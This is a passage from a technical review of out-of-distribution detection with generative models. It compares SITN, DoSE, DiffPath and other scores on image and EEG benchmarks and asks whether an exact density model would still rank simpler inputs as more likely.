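S_AD = −D · [1 + ln Φ(1) + ln(1 − Φ(1))] ≈ 1.01 D,

which is about 3,114 for D = 3,072. All its power lies at frequency zero, so S_CV is √(D − 1), or about 55. The vectors that Wang and colleagues built by repeating two coordinates also fail, since their power occupies at most two frequencies and S_CV is at least 39.

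The Gaussian signal from earlier sections shows what the spectral test adds. Suppose that its coefficients are the strengths of different frequencies. A flow-matching model then divides each coefficient by its expected standard deviation, so the power spectrum of the latent noise compares the input's power with the expected power, frequency by frequency. If a filter empties a share f of the frequencies, the ratio becomes

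S_CV = √(2/(1 − f) − 1).

Setting 10% of the coefficients to zero gives an S_CV of 1.11. With 3,072 values, chance variation has a standard deviation of about 0.026, so the filtered signal is four standard deviations from the value expected for unfiltered noise. Differences in amplitude between ID inputs can mask such a loss in the likelihood, but they do not affect S_CV, which stays the same when the whole signal is multiplied by a constant. The test also detects the signal in which half the coefficients are zero and the other half have doubled variance. Its expected log-likelihood is exactly that of unfiltered noise, but its S_CV is 1.73.

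Both statistics can miss some forms of dependence. For example, suppose a vector contains 1,536 Gaussian values, each followed by a copy with a random sign. The values still look normal, and their power is spread evenly over the frequencies, but half of the vector repeats the other half apart from the signs. Bomatter and colleagues acknowledge that no single test detects every form of dependence.

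### Combining the statistics and controlling false alarms

The two statistics have different scales, so SITN converts each into a quantile, the share of held-out ID images with an equal or lower value. The score is the larger of the two quantiles, so an input looks OOD if it fails either test.

Taking the maximum increases false alarms. If the two statistics are independent, a threshold of 0.95 flags 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%, of ID inputs instead of 5%. Bomatter and colleagues therefore split the held-out images in half, using one half to compute the quantiles and the other to find the distribution of their maximum. This works even when the statistics are strongly related. It also works for an imperfect flow, because the calibration uses real ID images rather than theoretical Gaussian values. A poor flow causes more missed OOD inputs, but not more false alarms.

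Their theorem bounds the error of this calibration, but loosely. For 5,000 held-out images and 95% confidence, the bound adds 14.6 percentage points to a nominal false positive rate of 5%. A simpler argument limits the error to 2.7 points. Once the first half of the images has been used to fix the quantiles, SITN is an ordinary score, so the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality can be applied to the other 2,500. On CIFAR-10 test images, the measured false positive rate closely followed the nominal rate.

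SITN is also faster to compute than the likelihood because it doesn't need the divergence integral. Its statistics add almost no time to running the flow backwards.

### Results on images

Bomatter and colleagues trained one flow-matching model on each of three datasets and computed four scores with it. The table gives the AUROCs.

| Trained on | OOD images | Likelihood | Typicality | DoSE | SITN |
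|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.105 | 0.790 | 0.802 | 0.946 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.496 | 0.421 | 0.432 | 0.671 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.980 | 0.954 | 0.984 | 0.986 |
| SVHN | CelebA | 0.999 | 0.995 | 0.997 | 0.996 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.728 | 0.688 | 0.717 | 0.910 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.179 | 0.656 | 0.776 | 0.986 |

SITN comes first on every pair except SVHN against CelebA, where all four scores are nearly perfect. It beats the complexity correction and WAIC on all six pairs. Its weakest result, 0.671 for faces under a CIFAR-10 model, is far from reliable.

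Part of SITN's lead over DoSE comes from how it combines its statistics. Replacing the maximum quantile with DoSE's kernel densities lowered SITN's AUROC from 0.946 to 0.915 on SVHN and from 0.671 to 0.615 on CelebA. This accounts for just over a fifth of the lead, and the rest must come from the statistics themselves. DoSE cannot simply adopt the maximum quantile, because both high and low values of its statistics can indicate an out-of-distribution input, while only high values do in SITN.

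The corrupted images of CIFAR-10-C allow a closer look at what each score detects. Every row pools all severity levels of one corruption.

| Corruption | Likelihood | Typicality | DoSE | SITN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| Contrast | 0.19 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Defocus blur | 0.26 | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Elastic distortion | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.74 |
| Fog | 0.33 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.64 |
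| Frost | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| Gaussian blur | 0.20 | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| Gaussian noise | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| Glass blur | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| Impulse noise | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| JPEG compression | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.65 | 0.97 |
| Motion blur | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.90 |
| Pixelation | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| Saturation | 0.57 | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Shot noise | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
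| Snow | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.96 |
| Spatter | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.97 |
| Speckle noise | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Zoom blur | 0.20 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Average | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.85 |

SITN beats every other score on 11 of the 19 corruptions, DoSE does so on contrast, frost, Gaussian blur and saturation, and typicality does so on none. On the four kinds of noise, the plain likelihood is at least as good as any other score.

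SITN's largest gains are on JPEG compression and pixelation. Both leave a regular grid of blocks in the image, which can produce correlations in the latent noise. An ablation supports this explanation for pixelation, because the spectral statistic detects it much better than the Anderson–Darling statistic does. The spectral statistic is also much better at detecting motion blur, while the Anderson–Darling statistic is more sensitive to brightness.

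SITN is worst at detecting contrast and fog corruptions, perhaps because the training photographs vary widely in contrast. A flow that has learned this variation can map a faded photograph to ordinary noise. If log-amplitudes had a standard deviation of 0.94, as in the curve fitted to ImageNet likelihoods, halving the contrast would move an image by only about three quarters of a standard deviation. The length of its latent vector would shift by a similar fraction of its own spread, which is far too little to detect reliably.

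### Complexity and constant backgrounds

To check for complexity bias, Bomatter and colleagues plotted each score against PNG file size for CIFAR-10 test images and fitted a quadratic curve. Likelihood, typicality and DoSE all depended strongly on file size, but SITN did not. Every image in these plots is in-distribution, so unfamiliar images cannot have caused this dependence.

SITN also did better on the images with the most extreme scores. When the researchers pooled the CIFAR-10 and SVHN test images, the 150 that the likelihood ranked as most OOD were all from CIFAR-10, and CIFAR-10 images also dominated the top 150 for typicality and DoSE. All but a few of SITN's top 150 were from SVHN. SVHN images make up 72% of the pool, so a random selection of 150 would contain about 108 of them.

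SITN nevertheless has trouble with images that have large areas of constant background. These areas remain visible in the latent noise and raise the Anderson–Darling statistic, both for CIFAR-10 photographs and for house numbers. Calibration keeps the overall false positive rate at its target, but images with plain backgrounds make up a disproportionate share of the false positives.

This probably also limits SITN at strict thresholds. Only 18 of the pooled images reached the maximum score of 1, which requires at least one statistic to match or exceed its highest value on the calibration images. A user who wanted almost no false alarms would therefore miss nearly all the house numbers, despite the AUROC of 0.946.

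Bomatter and colleagues suspect that their network's UNet architecture causes the problem, but digital images may present a more basic obstacle. A patch with exactly the same colour in every pixel can vary in only three directions, one for each colour channel, whatever its size. A smooth invertible map cannot turn these three directions into hundreds of independent Gaussian values, so if such patches are common in the training images, even a perfect network would fail on them. Dequantisation noise would remove this obstacle in principle, because it makes every pixel vary independently by up to one brightness level.

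### Why DoSE scored lower than in 2020

Morningstar and colleagues reported in 2020 that DoSE with kernel densities had an AUROC of 0.973 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN and 0.976 for CIFAR-10 against CelebA. In 2026, the same method scored 0.802 and 0.432 on the same pairs. The results for models trained on SVHN barely changed.

Image resizing is an obvious possible cause of the drop on faces, since correcting for it lowered the AUROC of DiffPath, a diffusion-based detector, from 0.999 to 0.502 in the experiment described at the start. Heng, Thiery and Soh (2024) made this correction in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with a Single Unconditional Diffusion Model* by shrinking the faces to 32 × 32 and then enlarging both datasets to the model's 64 × 64, so that both were equally blurred. With CelebA as the ID data, the same correction lowered the AUROC from 0.998 to 0.807.

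However, the direction of resizing cannot explain DoSE's decline. Morningstar and colleagues' Glow models have 3,072 latent values, the same number as a 32 × 32 colour image, so both teams must have shrunk the faces. CIFAR-10 and SVHN images are already this size, so resizing cannot explain the fall from 0.973 to 0.802.

For faces, a difference in how the two teams shrank the images may still matter. Shrinking an image without smoothing it first leaves jagged edges, which add fine detail. This would make faces less likely under a CIFAR-10 model, and ordinary photographs more likely under a model trained on such faces. The 2020 likelihoods differ from the 2026 ones in this way. In 2020 the likelihood had an AUROC of 0.914 for CIFAR-10 against CelebA and 0.404 with the datasets swapped, compared with 0.496 and 0.728 in 2026. This pattern suggests that the shrinking method matters, though a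 difference between the models could also produce it.

Memorisation explains very little of the drop on SVHN. When Bomatter and colleagues fitted DoSE to validation images instead of training images, the AUROC on SVHN rose only from 0.802 to 0.812, and on CelebA it fell slightly.

That leaves the model as the most likely cause on SVHN. The AUROC for typicality, which uses only the likelihood, fell from 0.870 in 2020 to 0.790 in 2026. Adding the noise term and the log-determinant raised the AUROC by 0.103 in 2020, while adding the noise term and the divergence integral raised it by only 0.012 in 2026. The two terms evidently separate house numbers from photographs much better in a regularised Glow than in a flow-matching model. One reason may be that Glow's training maximises the sum of the two terms, while flow matching never computes either.

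The weight penalty that Morningstar's team used against memorisation may have helped Glow in another way. Jiang and colleagues trained a small Glow and a larger one on CIFAR-10. The two models had similar likelihood histograms, and the larger one generated much better images, but the smaller one was better at detecting house numbers with the group test. The penalty also limits a model, so it could have a similar effect. Testing this would require running DoSE on both kinds of model, with and without the penalty, on the same images.

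### DiffPath and the opposite premise

Heng and colleagues found that a diffusion model trained on ImageNet or CelebA also turns images from other datasets into something close to Gaussian noise, which seems to contradict SITN. If OOD inputs also end up as ordinary noise, the final noise contains little information for detecting them, so DiffPath measures the path from image to noise. One model can then serve for many ID datasets without retraining.

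The network estimates the noise ε in a partly noised image. DiffPath follows an image towards noise in about ten steps and adds up the squared lengths of these estimates. The squared lengths measure how fast the path changes. A second sum uses the difference between successive estimates, which reflects the path's curvature. The theory predicts that the first sum will differ between distributions, but not which distribution will have the larger value. DiffPath therefore fits a density to the values for ID images and flags images with rare values, as DoSE does. With the ImageNet model on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, the first sum had an AUROC of 0.856 and the second 0.965. The likelihood of a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10 had an AUROC of 0.091.

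A squared length does not depend on signs, so the one-number version based on curvature cannot distinguish a photograph from its negative (AUROC 0.500). The six-number version, which sums the first, second and third powers of the estimates and of their differences, scores 0.994 on the same task. It is better on average, but on CIFAR-10 against SVHN it lowers the ImageNet model's AUROC from 0.965 to 0.856.

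The two teams probably start from opposite premises because they mean different things by "close to Gaussian". Heng and colleagues judged the noise by eye and saw traces of the original image in some cases. But OOD inputs can map to noise that looks ordinary and still fails a statistical test. For example, a vector of 3,072 Gaussian values looks the same when each value shrinks by 10%, yet the KL divergence from a standard Gaussian is then about 32 nats, enough for near-certain detection. Bomatter and colleagues instead attribute the opposite premises to the models, contrasting their deterministic, invertible flows with stochastic diffusion models. However, DiffPath also follows a deterministic path, given by the diffusion model's differential equation, and that path is invertible when the equation is solved exactly.

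The next table compares SITN with DiffPath and two other diffusion-based scores that Heng and colleagues ran on the same six pairs. Mahmood's multiscale score uses gradient lengths at several noise levels. The inpainting score measures how well the model restores masked parts of an image.

| Trained on, or ID data | OOD images | SITN | DiffPath, CelebA model | DiffPath, ImageNet model | Multiscale | Inpainting |
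|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.946 | 0.910 | 0.856 | 0.957 | 0.992 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.671 | 0.897 | 0.502 | 1.000 | 0.557 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.986 | 0.939 | 0.943 | 0.976 | 0.919 |
| SVHN | CelebA | 0.996 | 0.979 | 0.964 | 0.995 | 0.890 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.910 | 0.998 | 0.807 | 0.910 | 0.989 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.986 | 1.000 | 0.981 | 0.996 | 1.000 |

SITN beats DiffPath's ImageNet model on every pair, but DiffPath's CelebA model beats SITN on three. On CIFAR-10 against CelebA, the CelebA model has an unfair advantage because it was trained on faces, which it must flag as OOD. DiffPath models trained on CIFAR-10, SVHN or ImageNet all score about 0.5 on this pair.

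The multiscale score matches or beats SITN on four pairs and is almost level with it on the other two. Bomatter and colleagues have therefore shown that SITN improves on likelihood-based scores, but not that it is the best generative score. The multiscale score's perfect result on faces calls for some caution, because the score includes very low noise levels, where any traces of shrinking the images would be clearest, and the two studies may have shrunk the faces differently.

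### Newer diffusion-based scores

Several later scores measure how a diffusion model removes noise from an input. The simplest is the reconstruction error, which should be larger for unfamiliar inputs. In *EigenScore*, Shoushtari, Wang and colleagues (2025) instead measure the model's uncertainty about the clean image. Many clean images are compatible with the same noisy one, and their score sums the largest eigenvalues of the covariance of these clean images at several noise levels. They criticise DiffPath because its statistics can be either higher or lower for OOD inputs, and argue that uncertainty is consistently higher.

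Their argument shows that a denoiser trained on ID data does worse on OOD inputs than one trained on the OOD data. It does not show that the ID denoiser does worse on OOD inputs than on ID inputs. Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic (2026), in *DUO*, make the difference explicit by splitting the gap in reconstruction error into two parts:

OOD error − ID error = difference in difficulty + mismatch.

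The mismatch is never negative, but if the OOD inputs are easier to denoise, the first part is negative and can outweigh it. The OOD inputs then have lower reconstruction error than the in-distribution inputs.

The Gaussian signal shows that complexity bias can return in this form. For a coefficient with variance s² and noise of variance σ², the best denoiser multiplies the noisy value by w = s²/(s² + σ²). Its mean squared error is wσ² on clean ID data but only w²σ² if the coefficient has been erased, so inputs with missing detail always have lower expected error. The covariance that *EigenScore* measures is the same for every input in this signal, so it cannot distinguish OOD inputs from ID ones. Its success on images must come from structure that a Gaussian lacks.

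*DUO* combines the reconstruction error with a measure of how much the network's internal features change when the input changes slightly. It chooses a layer without OOD data by testing how well each one separates ID images from their rotated and flipped copies. Javid and colleagues report that its average AUROC on their 12 main dataset pairs is about 6 points above that of the strongest earlier method, and that it runs more than 30 times as fast as *EigenScore*. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging via Diffusion Trajectories* (2025) applies path-based scores to medical images, for which Heng and colleagues had warned that a model of everyday photographs might not be suitable.

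Most of these scores still separate CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100 poorly. DiffPath reaches 0.590 with its CelebA model, and the multiscale score reaches 0.615. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports higher results with the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input lies from the ID average relative to the spread of the data. With features from DINOv3, an encoder trained without labels, this distance reaches 0.923 on CIFAR-100, 0.990 on SVHN and 1.000 on CelebA. With features from the older DINOv2, it reaches 0.952 on CIFAR-100 but only 0.829 on SVHN.

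## Would a perfect density model still fail?

Most of the alternatives to the likelihood treat it as a poor score, but every likelihood in the image and EEG experiments came from a trained network that only approximates the true density of the ID data. If errors in that approximation cause the reversals, better density models should fix them. But if the exact density would rank inputs the same way, a better model cannot help, and detection needs another score or another representation of the data.

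### The case for estimation error

Zhang and colleagues argue that the failure comes from errors in the model, and that a perfect density model would separate CIFAR-10 from the house numbers in SVHN. They argue that no image drawn from the distribution behind CIFAR-10 would be a house number, so the two datasets have disjoint supports. A distribution's support is the set of inputs where its density is positive. The exact density would then be positive for every CIFAR-10 image and zero for every house number, which would give the likelihood an AUROC of 1. A model that gives house numbers the higher density must therefore have estimated their density wrongly. Zhang and colleagues admit that the assumption of disjoint supports is untestable.

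This explanation has to account for why models trained on CIFAR-10 never generate house numbers. If the ID distribution is uniform over a million images and there are 100 OOD images, a model could take 0.01% of the probability from the ID images and spread it evenly over the OOD ones. Each OOD image would then have a probability of 10^−6, slightly more than any ID image, so the AUROC would be 0. Yet the model would generate an OOD image only once in 10,000 draws on average, and its average log-likelihood on ID images would be only 0.0001 nats below the best possible. A good generator can be a very bad detector if there are few OOD images compared with ID images. Zhang and colleagues think it plausible that there are comparatively few images of house numbers and digits, because far more combinations of pixels produce a texture than a smooth surface.

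Under the typical-set explanation, OOD inputs can instead have high density under the true distribution. Nalisnick and colleagues stated this explanation for the model's typical set, without assuming that the model is accurate or inaccurate, and later work applied it to the data distribution. Zhang and colleagues object that the in-distribution and OOD supports must then overlap, which makes perfect detection impossible. This is true, but it is a weak objection because the unavoidable error can be negligible. For example, the Gaussian signal from earlier sections and a copy faded to a tenth of its contrast both have the whole space as their support, but with 3,072 coefficients, the best test between them has error rates that add up to less than 10^−1,000.

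They also object that a wrong model can then detect OOD data better than the exact one. To show this, they treated a Glow trained on CIFAR-10 as the true distribution, drew 40,000 training images from it, and trained a smaller Glow on them for 50 epochs. The smaller model fitted new samples worse, at 3.67 bits per dimension against 3.45 for the exact density. But with CelebA faces as the OOD data, its likelihood had an AUROC of 0.98, compared with 0.96 for the exact density. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the best detector depends on the OOD density as well as the ID density, so an error in the model can happen to help.

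Their last objection is that the typical set is an arbitrary choice. Take 100 tosses of a coin that lands heads 75% of the time. The all-heads sequence is about 850 billion times as probable as any one sequence with 75 heads, but it lies outside the typical set. Replacing one of the typical sequences with the all-heads sequence gives a set of the same size with slightly more probability, so a small set with nearly all the probability can include all heads. Excluding it makes sense only if all-heads sequences are a likely kind of anomaly, which is an assumption about the OOD data.

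Zhang and colleagues prove that every score depends on such assumptions, even with exact knowledge of the ID distribution. In one example, they draw points from a two-dimensional standard Gaussian and flip the sign of the second coordinate whenever the two coordinates have opposite signs. Each point stays at the same distance from the centre, so its density under the Gaussian doesn't change. The likelihood and typicality scores therefore both have an AUROC of 0.5 against the new distribution, while checking whether the signs agree gives 0.75, the best possible value. For almost any score, a similar construction yields an OOD distribution that the score cannot detect.

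### The same inputs in other coordinates

Le Lan and Dinh reach the opposite conclusion about the model: they assume that the density is exact and show that it can still mislead. Their starting point is that an invertible change of coordinates keeps all the information about an input, so it should not change whether the input is an anomaly. But it does change the density. In one dimension, if z = f(x), then

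p(z) = p(x) / |f′(x)|.

A hypothetical factory makes cubes whose side length x is between 0 and 1 cm and has density p(x) = 2x. An inspector could record each cube's side length, face area or volume. For each measurement, the table gives the density of a small cube and a large one, and the cubes that Bishop's rule flags at a false positive rate of 5%.

| Recorded quantity | Density at side 0.3 | Density at side 0.9 | Cubes flagged |
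|---|---|---|---|
| Side, x | 0.60 | 1.80 | Sides below 0.22 |
| Face area, x² | 1.00 | 1.00 | No ranking, since all densities are equal |
| Volume, x³ | 2.22 | 0.74 | Sides above 0.97 |

The cubes are the same in every row, and so are the probabilities. For instance, 6% of cubes have sides between 0.25 and 0.35 cm whichever quantity the inspector records. But recording the volume squeezes the small cubes into a short interval and spreads out the large ones, which reverses their ranking by density. Typicality doesn't help either, because when the inspector records areas, every cube has exactly the average log-density and none looks atypical.

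Face area is a special case of a general method. Applying a variable's cumulative distribution function to the variable makes its density uniform, and a similar construction works in any number of dimensions. Le Lan and Dinh prove that, for a density that is positive everywhere on a convex space, an invertible change of coordinates that alters only one coordinate can give the points almost any chosen densities.

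A change of coordinates can alter which points have higher density even when it leaves the overall distribution unchanged. For a standard Gaussian in two or more dimensions, Le Lan and Dinh construct such a change that swaps the densities of a chosen inlier and a chosen outlier.

This also affects tests on latent noise. If a perfect flow maps the data to standard Gaussian noise, then the same flow followed by a rotation is also perfect. SITN flags the vector of 3,072 ones, but some rotation maps that vector to an ordinary-looking draw of the same length, which SITN would accept. Even with a perfect fit, the individual inputs that SITN flags therefore depend on the architecture and training method, because these select one of the many perfect maps.

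The likelihood ratios described earlier avoid the problem, but only by requiring a guess about the anomalies.

Cameras and image processing make such changes of coordinates all the time, so the argument matters in practice. But it shows only that the ranking depends on the coordinates, not that pixel values are a bad choice or that house numbers should score highly when pixel values are used. It also doesn't apply directly to discrete inputs, as Le Lan and Dinh acknowledge. Relabeling the 256 brightness levels one for one doesn't change any image's probability. Autoregressive models that assign probabilities to discrete images also show the reversal, so the choice of coordinates cannot be the whole explanation.

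Zhang and colleagues also reply that an input outside the support of the ID distribution has zero density in any coordinates, so no change of coordinates can rank it above the ID data. Le Lan and Dinh answer that adding even slight Gaussian noise to the images makes the density positive everywhere.

That answer is correct, but a positive density can still be very low. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of one brightness level, and a house number differs from the nearest possible CIFAR-10 photograph by 10 levels at each pixel value. The noise gives the house number a positive density, but its log density is about 154,000 nats below the photograph's, so it would still rank far below every ID image. How low the density is at OOD inputs therefore matters more than whether the supports overlap.

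### Entropy against divergence

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, express this as a comparison between two numbers, using the decomposition behind Kim and Yoon's noise method. For OOD data with density q and a model with density p, write log p as log q − log(q/p) and average over q:

E_q[log p(x)] = E_q[log q(x)] − E_q[log(q(x)/p(x))] = −H(q) − KL(q ‖ p).

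If p is the exact ID density, the average log-density of ID data is −H(p), because the divergence of p from itself is zero. OOD data therefore score higher on average exactly when

H(p) − H(q) > KL(q ‖ p).

Because KL divergence is never negative, data with more entropy than the ID data cannot have a higher average log-likelihood under the exact ID density. This fits the observed reversals, in which models trained on complex datasets assign higher likelihood to simple ones, but not the other way round.

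A single Gaussian coefficient shows that the condition is easy to meet. Let the coefficient have variance 1 in the ID data, and let an alteration multiply it by 0.1. Its entropy changes by log 0.1, a fall of 2.30 nats. The divergence of the altered coefficient from the original is

KL(q ‖ p) = ½(0.01 − 1 − log 0.01) = 1.81 nats.

The expected log-density under the exact density therefore rises by 2.30 − 1.81 nats, or 0.495 without rounding. This matches the earlier filtering formula, (1 − a²)/2 with a = 0.1. Stronger fading increases both the fall in entropy and the divergence without limit, but the fall in entropy is always larger, by up to half a nat. No improvement to the model could prevent this rise, because the model is already exact.

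Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem did not measure the entropies of real images, which is hard in high dimensions. The early Glow experiments allow a rough estimate if each dataset's average score under a model trained on it stands in for its entropy. CIFAR-10 then has an entropy of 3.464 bits per dimension and SVHN has 2.057, a difference of 1.407, or about 3,000 nats per image. SVHN scores 2.389 under the CIFAR-10 model, so its divergence from that model is about 0.332 bits per dimension, or 700 nats. The entropy difference is more than four times the divergence, and subtracting the divergence from it gives SVHN's familiar log-likelihood lead of about 2,290 nats.

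On these figures, the exact CIFAR-10 density ranks house numbers below CIFAR-10 images on average only if the house-number distribution's divergence from it exceeds 3,000 nats, rather than 700. If the supports are disjoint, the divergence is infinite and the condition holds. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem note that a perfect model would then give house numbers an average log-likelihood of minus infinity. Trained models do not, so the two researchers accept that poor fit may be part of the problem.

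In one simple case, a divergence corresponds to a total probability. Suppose that p gives house-number images the right probabilities relative to one another and can be wrong only about how often house numbers occur. A divergence of 700 nats then means that house numbers make up about one image in 10^300 under p, and 3,000 nats means about one in 10^1,300. The disagreement about the likelihood would then be about the difference between two probabilities too small to measure with any dataset, and training sets drawn from the two distributions would look the same.

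This is a reason to doubt that more data alone will fix the reversals. Maximum-likelihood training penalises a model heavily for giving too little density to ID images, but hardly at all for placing a tiny amount of probability elsewhere. How the model's architecture extrapolates determines which of the two values the model ends up near. Zhang and colleagues similarly suspect that the errors come from the combination of architecture and maximum-likelihood training.

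The average scores alone do not determine the AUROC. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem use Chebyshev's inequality to show that if OOD data score higher than ID data by μ on average, and the difference between a random OOD score and a random ID score has variance σ², then the likelihood's AUROC is at most σ²/μ². For Glow on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, the average difference is 1.07 bits per dimension and the standard deviation is about 0.55 in each dataset, which gives a bound of about 0.53. The measured AUROCs are much lower. The bound becomes useful when the scores vary little, as in the Gaussian signal.

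The identity also shows why likelihood ratios can help. If r is the background density, the entropy terms cancel, and the average log ratio on OOD data is KL(q ‖ r) − KL(q ‖ p). Detection still isn't guaranteed, because this difference also depends on how far the OOD data are from the background. This is consistent with the ratio's erratic results on other image pairs.

### Which shifts each argument covers

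Zhang's argument is strongest for semantic shifts in which the new content could not occur in the ID data. If a photograph of a face has zero density under a distribution of animals and vehicles, an exact model would detect it perfectly. Real datasets don't separate content as strictly as the argument requires, because a photograph of a truck may include a face or a number.

The entropy argument applies to alterations that remove variation but leave inputs that could still belong to the ID data, such as blur, low contrast, low-pass filtering and resampling to a higher rate. For example, a slightly blurred photograph could still come from an ID set of photographs. Brain recordings provide direct evidence of this overlap, because the clean segments from the ID test set to which Bomatter and Gouk's model gives the highest likelihood are completely flat. A complete loss of signal therefore does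 occur in the ID data. The Gaussian example gives good reason to expect that an exact density would also fail on shifts of this kind.

Added noise usually raises both the entropy and the divergence, so the exact density should detect it, as trained models generally do.

Le Lan and Dinh's result covers any shift between continuous distributions where the ID density is positive, but it doesn't predict which shifts a detector will miss in a given set of coordinates. It is better read as a reason for users to justify their choice of coordinates, whether those are pixels or learned features.

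### What trained models can and cannot show

On CIFAR-10 against SVHN, the likelihood's AUROC was 0.064 with a Glow in 2020 and still only 0.105 with Bomatter and colleagues' flow-matching model in 2026. If estimation error caused the reversals, one might expect them to have shrunk more as models improved.

This persistence is evidence that the reversal isn't specific to Glow, but it doesn't rule out estimation error. Flow matching produces good samples without maximising the likelihood, and Zhang's example shows that a good generator can still rank OOD images first. The two networks may also share the bias towards generic local structure that Kirichenko and colleagues found in flows, which could cause the same error in both.

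The EEG study's test with growing training sets is a more controlled comparison because only the amount of training data changes. Bomatter and Gouk added either more people or more segments per person, and kept the validation and test data fixed. Most scores became better at detecting the 200 Hz resampling, and adding segments from new people helped more than adding the same number from people already included. Only the likelihood became worse, as mentioned earlier.

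If more data brings the model closer to the exact density, this decline suggests that the exact density also ranks the resampled segments above clean ones. The Gaussian signal shows how better estimation can worsen detection. If a model overestimates the variance of a weak coefficient by a factor of four, erasing that coefficient raises the model's expected log-density by an eighth of a nat. Under the exact density, the increase is half a nat, so the reversal grows as the model learns the correct variance.

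Still, the experiment covers only one alteration, one dataset and one architecture. More data reduces random error but not bias from the architecture, so the model might be converging on the wrong density. The result is therefore good evidence against a simple shortage of data as the explanation, but only moderate evidence about the exact density.

Zhang and colleagues also found that models with nearly equal held-out likelihood can differ greatly in out-of-distribution detection. They trained PixelCNN++ on clothing images in two ways, with five models each. Ordinary training gave an average log-likelihood of −1,550 nats per image and an AUROC of 0.097 against handwritten digits. Training that also pushed down the likelihood of digits gave −1,562 nats, less than 1% lower, and an AUROC of 1.000. The architecture can therefore represent a density that separates digits from clothing. But the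 second set of models needed digits during training, so their success does not show that the exact density of clothing images would separate the two.

Typicality and DoSE can succeed even if the typical-set explanation is false, so their success does not confirm it. Zhang and colleagues point out that if a model wrongly gives OOD images very high likelihoods, those likelihoods will be rare among training images. Both scores can then detect the images by compensating for the model's error.

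Separating these possibilities requires an experiment with a known ID density. Zhang's test has one because it uses Glow as the true distribution, but faces are a poor choice of OOD data because the exact density already ranks them correctly. House numbers would be more informative. If the larger Glow scores them at about 2.4 bits per dimension, as the earlier one did, they will have higher likelihood than its own samples, which score 3.45, and the exact density will fail. Wang and colleagues' Gaussian model of CIFAR-10 also suggests that an exact density can fail. It ranked house numbers above real CIFAR-10 images, and samples from a Gaussian with the same mean and covariance would have the same average log-likelihood as those images.

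Both examples show that an exact density can fail to detect real house numbers as out-of-distribution. But Glow and the Gaussian have positive density everywhere, and someone who attributes such failures to estimation error can reply that the true distribution of photographs does not have this property.

A better experiment would use two known distributions and apply the same filter to both. In one, the fine-detail coefficients are Gaussian, so values near zero are common and the exact density ranks filtered signals above clean ones. In the other, the size of each coefficient never falls below half its typical value, so filtered signals lie outside the support and the exact density has an AUROC of 1. Researchers could train the same architectures on growing samples from each distribution and compare every learned likelihood with the exact one. If the learned likelihood still ranked filtered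 signals higher under the second distribution, the cause would be estimation error, and researchers could test whether more data or a larger model removes it.

Deciding which distribution real data resemble more closely would require a separate measurement. Nobody can estimate the full density of photographs or brain recordings reliably enough to check its support, but researchers can count how often clean inputs have almost no fine detail.

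## When generative scores beat classifier scores

If the in-distribution data have class labels, a detector can use classifier scores as well as generative ones. Generative scores do much better than classifier scores at detecting altered brain recordings. On photographs of new classes, however, classifier scores do fairly well, while generative scores computed from pixels stay close to chance.

### How classifier scores work

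The maximum softmax probability (MSP) comes from the classifier's raw outputs f₁, …, f_K, one per class, called logits. The energy score skips the softmax and combines the logits directly:

E(x) = −log Σₖ exp(fₖ(x)).

High energy marks an input as OOD. Energy and maximum softmax probability (MSP) can disagree because the softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Logits of 12 and 2 give the same MSP as logits of 6 and −4, but their energies are about −12 and −6, so the second input scores as more OOD by energy.

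ODIN (Out-of-Distribution Detector for Neural Networks) modifies the MSP by dividing the logits by a large temperature, typically 1,000, before the softmax and by shifting each input slightly along the gradient. The shift should affect ID inputs more than OOD ones. With only two classes, the temperature cannot change the ranking of inputs, because the larger probability always rises with the gap between the two logits.

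Activation shaping (ASH) works one step earlier in the network. It sets most of the activations in a late layer to zero, rescales the rest, and computes the energy from the resulting logits.

The Mahalanobis score ignores the logits and uses the features φ(x) that feed the final layer. With μ_c the average features of class c and Σ a covariance matrix shared by all classes, it is

M(x) = min_c (φ(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(x) − μ_c).

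A high value means the input is far from every class. Computing this classifier score amounts to fitting one Gaussian per class to the learned features, so the score is itself based on a simple density model.

### Li and colleagues' objection

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu et al., 2025) argues that no refinement of classifier-based scores can remove their basic flaw. A classifier is trained to separate its own classes, and nothing in that training requires it to learn anything else. Logit scores measure whether the classifier is unsure which in-distribution label to choose, and feature scores measure whether an input's features are far from those of the training data. An input can come from a different distribution and meet neither condition.

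A ResNet-18 trained on only three CIFAR-10 classes (airplanes, cats and trucks) was 95% accurate, but its features for dogs almost entirely overlapped with those for cats. The Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 0.537 for detecting dogs as out-of-distribution.

Even when the features contain the right information, the detector may have no way to select the useful ones. Li and colleagues kept only the directions in feature space that worked best for detecting a given OOD dataset, which improved the Mahalanobis AUROC by more than ten points on average. But directions chosen for ImageNet-OOD, a set of photographs from classes outside ImageNet-1K, made the score worse at detecting textures and wildlife photographs.

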